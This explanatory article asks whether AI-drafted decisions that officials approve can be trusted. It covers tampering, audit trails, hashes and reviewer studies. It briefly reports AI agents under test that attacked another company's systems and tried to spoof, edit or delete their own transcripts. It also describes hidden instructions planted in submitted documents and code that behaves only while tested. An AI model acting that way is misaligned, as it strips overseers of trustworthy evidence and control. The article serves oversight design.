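# Can people trust AI tools that draft the decisions they approve, and can tampering be detected?

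## What can go wrong between a person's decision and its record?

A drafting tool is an AI system that writes a decision, or a document recording one, for a person to approve. Such tools now write police reports, messages from clinics to patients, court filings and official letters. The approver is the person who reviews the draft and whose name appears on the result. Sign-off is when the approver adopts the draft as their own decision. The organisation then stores a document, called the record, which courts, colleagues and the people affected later treat as the decision.

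Public bodies tend to present the approver as the safeguard. Nevada's employment agency turned to Google for a tool to handle appeals over unemployment benefit. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the parties attend a hearing on Zoom, software produces a transcript, and the tool compares it with past cases and with state and federal law. An official called an appeals referee then receives a recommended decision to check. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026), published shortly before the planned launch. British ministers give a similar assurance about a tool that summarises asylum interviews. According to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*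 (2026), the tool is "an aid to case working" and officials cannot use it to decide a claim.

Human review protects a decision only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the draft and the organisation keeps the text the reviewer approved.

### Six steps from file to record

In a hypothetical case, a man leaves his warehouse job and claims unemployment benefit. A benefits officer reviews his file and concludes he left without good cause. She intends to refuse him benefit for six weeks and tell him he has thirty days to appeal. A drafting tool writes the letter.

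The chain starts with the source material: the employer's statement, the man's own account, and the transcript of a telephone interview. The officer means to decide on the whole file, but the tool may have worked from an incomplete version. A doctor's note may never have reached it, or the transcription software may have dropped a "not". In tests on old appeals, Nevada's tool sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that the agency had since fixed the problem.

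The draft may then give the wrong period, or cite the wrong law, as the Nevada tool also did in testing. It may also state the right result but give a reason the officer never had in mind, such as that the man failed to look for work. He would still get a refusal, but he would prepare his appeal against a finding that nobody made. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives figures for a related task, summarizing asylum interviews. In these pilots at the British interior ministry, technical specialists read every AI summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

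The text on the officer's screen can differ from the stored draft. The software that fetches and displays the draft may show an old version or leave out the last paragraph. If someone has tampered with the software, the screen can show "six weeks" while the file holds "six months".

The public assurances depend on human review. The officer may miss a mistake, or correct it and lose the correction when the page fails to save. She may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. If no warning appears about a missing doctor's note, she may assume that nothing is missing. The time that review takes also matters. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 more, while the old process took anywhere from 10 minutes to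 several hours. On those figures, the simplest appeals take longer with the tool than without it, unless the referee shortens the review.

When the officer clicks to approve a letter, the record has to link her click to a specific text. It can link to the wrong text if the tool regenerates the letter after her last edit, or if one click approves twenty letters together. A colleague may also click for her at an unlocked terminal. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper on keeping evidence of what AI agents do, lists unclear human approvals and mismatches between approved and executed actions among the threats to such systems.

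The last stage is the stored record, which may exist as a database entry, a printed letter and the claimant's own copy. A template may insert the wrong appeal deadline when the letter is printed, or someone may edit the database a month later. Sewell noted that Nevada's determinations could end up in court. By then the officer will have signed many other letters and may not remember the one in dispute. An audit trail, the stored history of drafts, edits and approvals behind a record, could establish what happened if the system kept one and nobody has altered it.

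*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) distinguishes what a voter intends, which nobody else can observe, from what the voter expresses to the machine. The distinction also applies to the officer, but she is in a weaker position than the voter, who at least touches a candidate's name. If she only clicks "approve", she expresses assent to whatever the screen showed, and unless she wrote "six weeks" down somewhere else, there is no other evidence of her decision.

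### Error, slant and tampering

Suppose the letter in the archive wrongly says six months. A reader cannot tell the cause from the wording. The tool may have made an error that nobody intended, or someone may have tampered, meaning that they deliberately changed the draft, the display, the record or the tool without authorisation.

A draft can be slanted even when every sentence is accurate, so an officer who checks it fact by fact will find nothing to correct. For example, it might present the employer's version first, use "confirmed" for the employer's statements and "alleged" for the claimant's, and mention the doctor's note only in half a line near the end. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argues that any summary of an asylum case has to omit, simplify and select, and that the omissions may affect the outcome unpredictably.

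The difference between slant and tampering is whether the change was authorized. If the agency's managers instruct the tool to stress the grounds for refusal, the drafts will be slanted, and this may be a scandal, but nobody has tampered with the tool. If a technician adds the same instruction without permission, that is tampering, even though the drafts may look exactly alike. Open Rights Group complains that nothing guarantees that prompts, the instructions given to the model, stay the same from case to case. The lack of a safeguard is not evidence that anyone has altered a prompt.

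Tampering could come from outsiders, insiders or the tool's vendor. Even without special access, an outsider such as a claimant or an employer could alter the draft by hiding instructions to the AI in a document they submit. An outsider with a stolen password has the same access as its owner. Among insiders, a colleague with editing rights can change a record, and a system administrator may be able to change the prompt, the display, the database and the audit trail that would have exposed the change. The vendor controls the tool itself, and a single change to it affects every officer in every agency that uses it.

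Anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems gains the same access. Appel and colleagues list this among the ways to compromise voting machines, along with components that arrive with malicious code already installed. They also warn that keeping a machine off the internet does not fully protect it, since researchers have shown that vote-changing viruses can spread through the cartridges officials use to load each new ballot. Nevada's precautions, which include state control of the encryption keys, limit who can read the data but do little to stop someone with legitimate access from misusing it.

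The AI system may itself interfere with the evidence. Brömme cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked another company's systems. The investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Although a tool that only writes letters is very different from those agents, the case is a reason not to give any drafting tool write access to its own audit trail.

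### Three things that trust can mean

Someone who asks whether an AI-drafted letter can be trusted may want to know whether the draft is accurate, whether the record matches what the officer approved, or whether the tool is the one the agency tested. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two.

An accurate draft is little evidence that the tool was tested or that the record is unchanged. The vendor may have swapped in an untested model that morning, and even if that model wrote the letter correctly, a clerk may have changed it in the database by the afternoon. An unchanged record is also little evidence that the tool was tested or that the draft was accurate. If an untested tool wrongly writes "six months" and the officer signs without noticing, the archive may preserve the mistake for years.

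A tool that passes its test can still get a single letter wrong. Nevada's contract requires a success rate of 90%, according to The Nevada Independent, meaning that state workers judge nine decisions in ten to be correct. A tool that just met this standard would produce one wrong ruling in ten, even if nobody changed the tool after the test. Someone could also alter the record after the referee approved the decision.

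In a sample of cases from its pilot of an AI summary tool, the Home Office found no effect, good or bad, on the quality of asylum decisions. But specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the finding applies to the tool combined with a full expert check. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that in the wider rollout, experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that sampling found a higher error rate than in the pilot. The group campaigns against these tools, so its framing calls for some caution. Even so, the pilot's result can't be assumed to hold when experts don't check every summary.

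### Software independence

Voting researchers have long studied machines that record people's choices, and these records are unusually hard to check. With a direct-recording electronic machine, the voter touches a screen and the machine stores the vote in its memory. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, pointed out that this produces only one set of records, with nothing independent to compare it against. The voter cannot inspect the memory, and because the ballot is secret, officials cannot ask the voter afterwards how they voted. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) therefore argues that nobody can be surer of the result than they are that the software is free of errors, free of tampering and properly installed.

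Testing can miss faults in how a machine records votes. Rivest and Wack describe an election that lost 4,400 votes because a machine that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. They thought that running test votes alongside the real ones would probably not have exposed the fault. Confirming that a machine runs the certified version of its software is not enough either, because that version may contain errors. In the published version of the paper, *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) adds that malicious code might receive a signal that a test is under way and work correctly until the test is over.

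Rivest and Wack call a voting system software independent if an unnoticed error or change in its software "cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". This doesn't require proof that the software is correct, but any failure that changes the outcome must leave evidence outside the software. The standard example is paper ballots that voters have checked, since people can count them by hand. If people can also use the ballots to restore the correct result without a new election, the system is strongly software independent.

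Rivest suggests testing a system by imagining that someone can secretly replace any program in it with their own, then asking whether that person could change the outcome without fear of detection. At the benefits office, they could if one system writes the letter, displays it, registers the click and stores the result, and no copy exists anywhere else. The change could be detected if the officer prints the letter, reads the paper, signs it in ink and locks a copy in a cabinet, because anyone could then compare the archive with the paper copy.

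That holds only while people read the paper and guard the cabinet. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that the definition rules out trusting software but leaves open what to trust instead, and that a paper trail is convincing only if it is complete and intact. Appel and colleagues also object that the word "undetectable" leaves open who must be able to detect an error and whether that person can prove it. A voter who sees the wrong name on a machine-printed ballot cannot prove which name she touched. They want systems to be contestable, so that public evidence can always reveal a wrong outcome, and defensible, so that officials can prove a right outcome right when someone falsely disputes it. A benefits agency needs both, because the officer may truthfully say she never approved six months, and in another case someone may make the same claim falsely. Unlike a vote, her approval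 is not secret, so the agency's system can keep evidence of it.

The definition of software independence does not cover slant in how choices are presented. Rivest gives the example of a screen that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters, which he excludes because no correct outcome exists until the voter has chosen. The definition also does not cover the accuracy of the officer's letter, since a software-independent system would preserve a bad decision as reliably as a good one.

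### Hashes and digital signatures

Paper is one way to leave a trace outside the software, but digital systems mostly rely on two others. One is a hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. In practice, the hash changes if any part of the file changes, so replacing "weeks" with "months" in the refusal letter produces a very different value. Someone who noted the hash on the day of sign-off can compute it again a year later, and if the two values match, the file is the same, byte for byte. A mismatch doesn't prove that the wording changed, because saving the same words in another format also changes the bytes. And as Brömme stresses, a matching hash does not establish who wrote the file, whether anyone authorised it or whether its contents are true. If someone swaps in a false letter before the system computes the hash, later checks of that letter will still show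 a match.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer's software computes the signature from the file and a private key, which is a long secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed which exact bytes. A typed name or scanned autograph gives no such assurance, because anyone can paste either under any text. If someone alters the officer's letter after she signs it digitally, the check fails, and they cannot produce a new valid signature without her private key. But the check does not show who used the key. If the agency's server holds the key and applies it each time she clicks "approve", whoever controls the server can sign in her name. And if her screen showed six weeks while the file said six months, her signature on the file would still be valid.

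## How often do approvers catch mistakes in AI drafts?

Researchers can measure how often people notice mistakes when reading a draft before they sign it. They plant known mistakes in drafts, give the drafts to professionals who do this work, and count how many mistakes the reviewers correct. The result is a detection rate, the share of wrong or altered items that reviewers notice and report.

The experiment closest to the officer's work comes from medicine. More than 100 American health systems use AI to help clinicians deal with the messages patients send through online portals. In a 2025 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly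 Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one dealt with all four.

Some of the errors were dangerous. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error.

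Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit in the audit trail is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. Of the physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The experiment gives only a rough figure because it tested 20 physicians in a simulation, with no patient waiting for the answer. All of them worked from drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the same signs when writing the reply themselves. Four of the 18 drafts had serious errors, which is probably a higher rate than most clinics see. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so physicians may miss a larger share in practice.

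### Drafts that clinicians discard

In daily use, clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs from October 2023 to August 2024 for 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system. These professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its prompts.

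Other hospitals report similar numbers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% from trials in working record systems. At one of these sites, the rate later reached 35.8%, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That 2.6% is a share of drafts in ordinary work, while the 35% to 45% in the simulation is a share of physicians given one particular faulty draft, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the low figure suggests that clinicians don't simply send whatever draft appears.

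The logs don't show whether clinicians reject the bad drafts and keep the good ones. They record that a clinician discarded a draft, but not why. The New York staff preferred concise drafts packed with information, so they may have discarded many for length alone. The system also wrote drafts for every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply. The share of drafts used doesn't measure how often clinicians catch errors. To learn whether discarding drafts protects patients, someone would have to count the errors left in the messages that clinicians did send.

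An agency that relies on its staff to discard bad drafts also loses much of the time it bought the tool to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports on a study of 146,000 portal conversations, presented in July 2026, whose researchers warn that editing a poor draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. One of them, the physician Tim Burdick, guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if doctors changed less than 30% of it.

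Distrust and inattention can also occur together. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, which on average did not improve their performance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to the AI's predictions, yet made less effort of their own when the AI was confident. A benefits officer could likewise ignore several good drafts and then approve a bad one without checking it carefully.

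### A harsh grade from a machine

The physicians' results cannot separate the difficulty of proofreading someone else's text from the effect of knowing that a machine wrote it. An experiment on teachers in Greece separates the two. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a wrong score, and varied only the score's supposed source and whether it was too high or too low. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

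*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which each teacher read student work in their own subject, next to a checklist of what the student had got right and wrong. The attached score was always five out of ten, which was too harsh for some teachers, whose student's work deserved an eight, and too generous for others, whose student's work deserved a two. Some teachers learned that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. All of them then gave a final grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

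When the score was too harsh, the teachers' grades remained 22% further from the right answer under the AI label. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient.

The researchers think teachers took severity as a sign of competence. The ability and responsibility that teachers attributed to the harsh algorithm statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. Yet when asked about AI in general, the teachers rated it less fair and less competent than a human colleague, and most said they did not want to use it. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology deferred the most. So an agency learns little about how staff will review drafts by asking whether they trust the tool, and it can't assume that the officers most confident with technology will be the best reviewers.

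Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is a harsh error. If officers behaved as the teachers did, they would be more likely to let through an AI's mistakes that hurt claimants than a colleague's mistakes of the same kind. This extrapolates from a single grading task in which a checklist more or less supplied the answer. Real cases are less clear-cut, officers see hundreds of them, and Megalokonomou cautions against applying the result directly to other professions.

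### Forged bank statements

The mistake may also lie in the evidence behind the draft. A loan officer who approves an AI-written recommendation relies on bank statements and pay slips that an applicant could have altered. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced people notice such alterations.

The researchers started with 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one person. AI agents rewrote the names, addresses and identifying numbers to create three fictitious applicants, leaving every amount, date and balance unchanged. This produced 134 PDF files, all of them forged. Three former underwriters or loan processors, hired through a freelancing site, each received one applicant's package with instructions to review it as usual and report any doubts about authenticity. Nobody told them the files had been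 altered.

The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) included a concern about something the forgers had changed. The reviewers flagged three other files for features that were also in the genuine originals, such as a large transfer out of a savings product.

All 14 well-founded concerns were about contradictory numbers. The editing process had left contradictions in many of the files, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers raised a well-founded concern in 9 of 23 cases where one file contained two different account numbers, 5 of 78 where the contradiction appeared only when comparing separate files, and 0 of 31 where the researchers found no contradiction. Some reviewers complained that backgrounds or transactions looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same.

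This study is very small, and its overall rate of 10.6% is weak evidence about loan reviewers in general. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study can't show how often the same people would have accused an honest applicant. One reviewer changed 18 "suspicious" marks to "clear" after reporting a labelling mistake, and the results use the corrected marks. The authors work for a company that sells software for detecting document fraud, so they have an interest in the finding that people do badly. The breakdown by type of contradiction is more useful than the overall rate. Reviewers exposed a few forgeries by comparing numbers, but none by looking closely at a page.

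### Why reviewers miss errors

One explanation is automation bias, and testing it requires comparing people who do the same task with and without a machine's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such a test. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

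The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six, a response rate of 97%. Students with the aid missed 2.44, a response rate of 59%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which does not match its own averages.) Both groups could see the instruments, but the aided students had partly stopped watching them.

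The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the gauges or the map, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. An agency that judged a drafting tool by total accuracy could reasonably buy it based on similar results, but the errors would then be concentrated in the cases the tool gets wrong, where the agency is counting on its officer to catch the mistake.

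In a second experiment, Skitka's group added a second crew member for half of the flights, put the word "Verify" beside the aid's instructions, and told some students that they must check every instruction. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Explicit training about the two kinds cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. These results give reason to doubt that a banner reading "Check this draft carefully" would achieve much, although undergraduates watching fast-moving gauges are in a very different situation from an officer reading a letter at her own pace.

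People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) studied tasks that resemble looking for knives in luggage or tumours in X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which recounts the study's figures, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In 1,000 images, that means about 35 misses out of 500 targets in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second, so total misses fall when targets are rare even though each target is about four times as likely to be missed.

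The effect persists despite training and professional stakes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

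If reading text works like searching images, a better drafting tool will produce fewer bad letters, but officers will catch a smaller share of those that remain. None of these studies tested this on letters. The officer's task is probably harder than searching images for a familiar object such as a knife, because she doesn't know in advance whether the mistake will be a wrong date or a wrong reason.

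Researchers disagree about how hard it is to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also produced more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses could be readily reduced when searchers could correct their answers, which suggests that haste causes many of them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to drifting attention instead. At a benefits office, planting known errors among real drafts would imitate the bursts of frequent targets, while a short delay before a letter goes out would give the officer a chance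 to reverse a hasty approval.

### How much checking is worth the time?

Approvers who check less as a tool improves are not necessarily being careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, October 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, sets out a simple model in which a draft contains a mistake with probability q and finding a mistake takes κ minutes on average. If a mistake not yet found is equally likely to be found in each minute, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). When κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of mistakes and ten minutes finds 86%, with each further minute finding fewer than the one before.

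Suppose also that a mistake takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with later if she doesn't. Checking then saves time on average only when q is above a threshold, q† = κ/(c − R). Above that threshold, she minimises the total time by checking each draft for V = κ ln(q/q†) minutes. In Lijo's example, a mistake takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to undo later, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the tool errs in 10% of them, and about four if it errs in 2%.

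In both cases, 0.85% of the letters go out with a mistake. The better tool saves eight minutes a letter but doesn't make the letters more accurate. In this model, the public gets more accurate letters only if checking becomes easier, letting a mistake through has worse consequences, fixing a mistake takes less work, or the tool becomes so good that nobody needs to check it. A reviewer who believes the tool is ten times as reliable as it is will let through up to ten times as many mistakes, while appearing faster when timed.

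The model assumes that the reviewer counts the later cost as her own. At the benefits office, it falls mainly on the claimant, who loses six weeks' money and has to appeal. If the officer's targets reward letters per hour, she may check as if the cost were far lower than it is. She also needs to know q, and agencies rarely tell their staff. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold.

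### What the draft leaves out

Some errors stay hidden however long a person reads the draft. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, separates two kinds of error in legal drafts. An error of commission is on the page: a misquoted source, say, or an invented court case. A reader can look it up. An error of omission is a material fact or a controlling precedent that the draft lacks, and nothing on the page points to it. (Skitka uses the same two words for errors by the person, who either obeys a wrong instruction or overlooks an event that the machine did not announce.)

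Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output cannot meet a lawyer's duty "even in principle". This seems right for a draft read by itself, such as a refusal letter that never mentions the doctor's note.

A reviewer who has the source in front of her can catch a mistake without redoing a large piece of work, but she has to think about the source independently of the draft. In one case from the Dartmouth research, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether the patient might be pregnant. In the Biro experiment, 15 of 20 physicians failed to think independently of the draft in the case of the child with ketoacidosis, although the patient's message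 was part of the task.

An organisation can require approvers to read a short message and note its main points before opening the draft, but applying the same rule to a 200-page case file would use up most of the time the tool saves.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can compare every figure in a draft with its source without getting bored. Lijo tested how well this works using two of Anthropic's Claude models. One wrote short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, taken from official filings that appeared after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of the briefs. The other model then reviewed them with a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time.

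The AI reviewer caught more of the planted errors with more lookups. It caught none without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. Each percentage is based on only 25 faulty drafts, but the zero stands out. A wrong revenue figure looks as plausible as a right one, so the AI couldn't find it just by reading the brief, much as the loan reviewers couldn't find a forgery just by looking at the page.

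Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and an undetected error as ten hours, so a full check saved time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. It looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews at an error rate of 2%, and checked every line in every review at rates of 10% or more.

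This made the reviewing model easy to mislead. In one set of 40 drafts, the true error rate was 30%, but the model's instructions gave it as 3%. The model made no lookups in 29 of the 40 cases, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model's output described the 3% figure as unverified, but the model then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

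A false statement about reliability could reach such a reviewer through a vendor's optimistic sales figures or someone tampering with its instructions. Either way, the draft would look normal. A fixed rule requiring the reviewer to look up every figure would remove its discretion to skip checks. Lijo also cites research on AI code review in which deleting misleading background information restored detection where warnings had failed.

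The experiment covers one reviewing model and one kind of brief, and the reviewer was in part following the arithmetic in its instructions. Lijo says the results do not directly describe people. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, but the experiment could not compare them because the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. That also weakens the case for a second AI. In a comparison on 20 sets of filings, drafting with one model and reviewing with the other cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and the review corrected nothing.

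Revenue figures suit this sort of check because each has one right value in a known place. The reason for refusing a benefit is harder to look up. If a doctor's note never reached the case file, a second AI working from that file can't find it either, so the officer would still need to ask the claimant whether anything was missing.

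## Does reading the draft first change the decision?

A draft with no factual mistakes can still change what the approver decides. Suppose the employer in the warehouse case says the man walked out after an argument about shifts, while the man says he left because lifting hurt his back. A doctor confirmed the back trouble, but in a note written nine days after he left. Careful officers could disagree about whether he had good cause to leave, but the tool has to draft one decision, and it drafts a refusal.

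The officer reads the refusal first, so she already has an answer in mind when she turns to the file. She now looks for something wrong with the refusal instead of asking whether he had good cause. She sees the employer's statement as confirmation and the doctor's note as an objection, which she may judge too weak to overturn the draft because of its awkward date. If the tool had drafted an award, she would have seen the note as confirmation and the argument about shifts as the objection. She may also stop reading sooner, since nothing in the file seems to need resolving.

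A person's final judgement stays close to the answer they saw first, even if they later adjust it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Unlike automation bias, it can affect an officer who checks every fact.

A finished draft may also make people less willing to say they can't decide yet. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never declined, whether they had asked for it or the screen displayed it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but participants still declined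 far less often than people without AI.

The advice was wrong by design, so we can't use the fall in accuracy to predict what would happen in ordinary use. For the benefits office, it is more worrying that people almost stopped answering "I don't know". In the warehouse case, the best next step may be to ring the doctor and ask when the back trouble began, but an officer with a complete letter in front of her may not think of it.

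### Recommendations that come with reasons

In a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI's recommendation changes people's decisions, and whether adding a written rationale changes them more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reports 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators, who screened 48 early-stage innovations entered in a social impact competition run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked unaided, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

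Evaluators working without AI sometimes match its recommendation by coincidence, so its influence is measured by the extra agreement among those who saw the recommendation. They were 19% more likely to side with the AI, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Those who also read its reasons sided with it even more often. Agreement was higher when the AI's explanation was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that people treated coherence as a sign that the explanation was correct.

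In the 2025 conference version of the study, both groups with AI made better decisions than the unaided group, and the written reasons added no further benefit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a newer version found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, because evaluators who read the reasons were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. These evaluators rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The two versions differ on whether the reasons cancel the benefit of the recommendations, but the reasons do not add to it in either version. The panel's opinion is also an imperfect measure, since some of the ideas it liked may fail.

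A benefits officer who reads a drafted refusal letter is in much the same position as the evaluators who read the reasons, because the letter has to include reasons. The agency could avoid this by having the tool show only a recommended outcome, or nothing, until the officer has chosen the outcome and the main ground for it. The tool would then write the letter, so the officer would still save the typing, which is a large part of what the agency wanted from the tool.

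Reasons may help when they are much easier to check than the decision itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people simply accepted the AI's decision. This suggests that a long paragraph about good cause would be of little use to the officer, but she could check a reference such as "see page 2 of the employer's statement" in seconds. A page reference won't help her decide how much weight to give the doctor's note.

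### Small corrections to large errors

Many official assurances rely on the approver being able to change the draft. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran an experiment at ETH Zurich to test what people do with that power, which they describe in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 students to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the estimates so that both sources gave almost the same number for each profile, and told the students that the sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

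When students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by seven percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they tended to change the badly wrong estimates by less when they did adjust them.

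A safeguard should do the opposite, and anchoring is one possible explanation. A student needs some idea of the right figure to notice that an estimate is off by 40 percentiles, and a student who reads the profile with the wrong number already in mind may never form one. Lack of skill could also explain the pattern, since these students had no special training in predicting maths scores. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the reviewer's expertise and on whether she can examine what the algorithm used. The officer knows the benefit rules and has the file, so she should do better than the students. Still, the experiment is a warning to agencies that promote a tool by promising human review, because the promise made people more willing to use the algorithm and the review made the results worse.

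### When advice improves the decision

The ETH students would have been more accurate if they had not changed the estimates. Influencing someone's judgement is harmful only if it moves the judgement away from the right answer, and in two experiments on how to display AI advice, people's judgements mostly moved closer to the right answer.

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, each participant saw a statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search. Their main measure is V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI's estimate is x. If the AI is well calibrated, a person who simply follows it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For example, following an estimate of 95% gives the right answer 95% of the time. Where V(x) is lower than the accuracy of following the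 AI, people make the result worse by using their own judgment. The researchers found this when the AI was confident that a statement was true and when it was confident that a statement was false.

Participants gave the AI's number too little weight, almost entirely because they overrated the quality of their own information. A simple theory of anchoring would predict the opposite, since they saw the number before doing any research. A probability alone may influence people less than a finished letter with a conclusion and reasons. Participants also learned the correct answer after every statement, while a benefits officer may hear nothing more about a case unless the claimant appeals.

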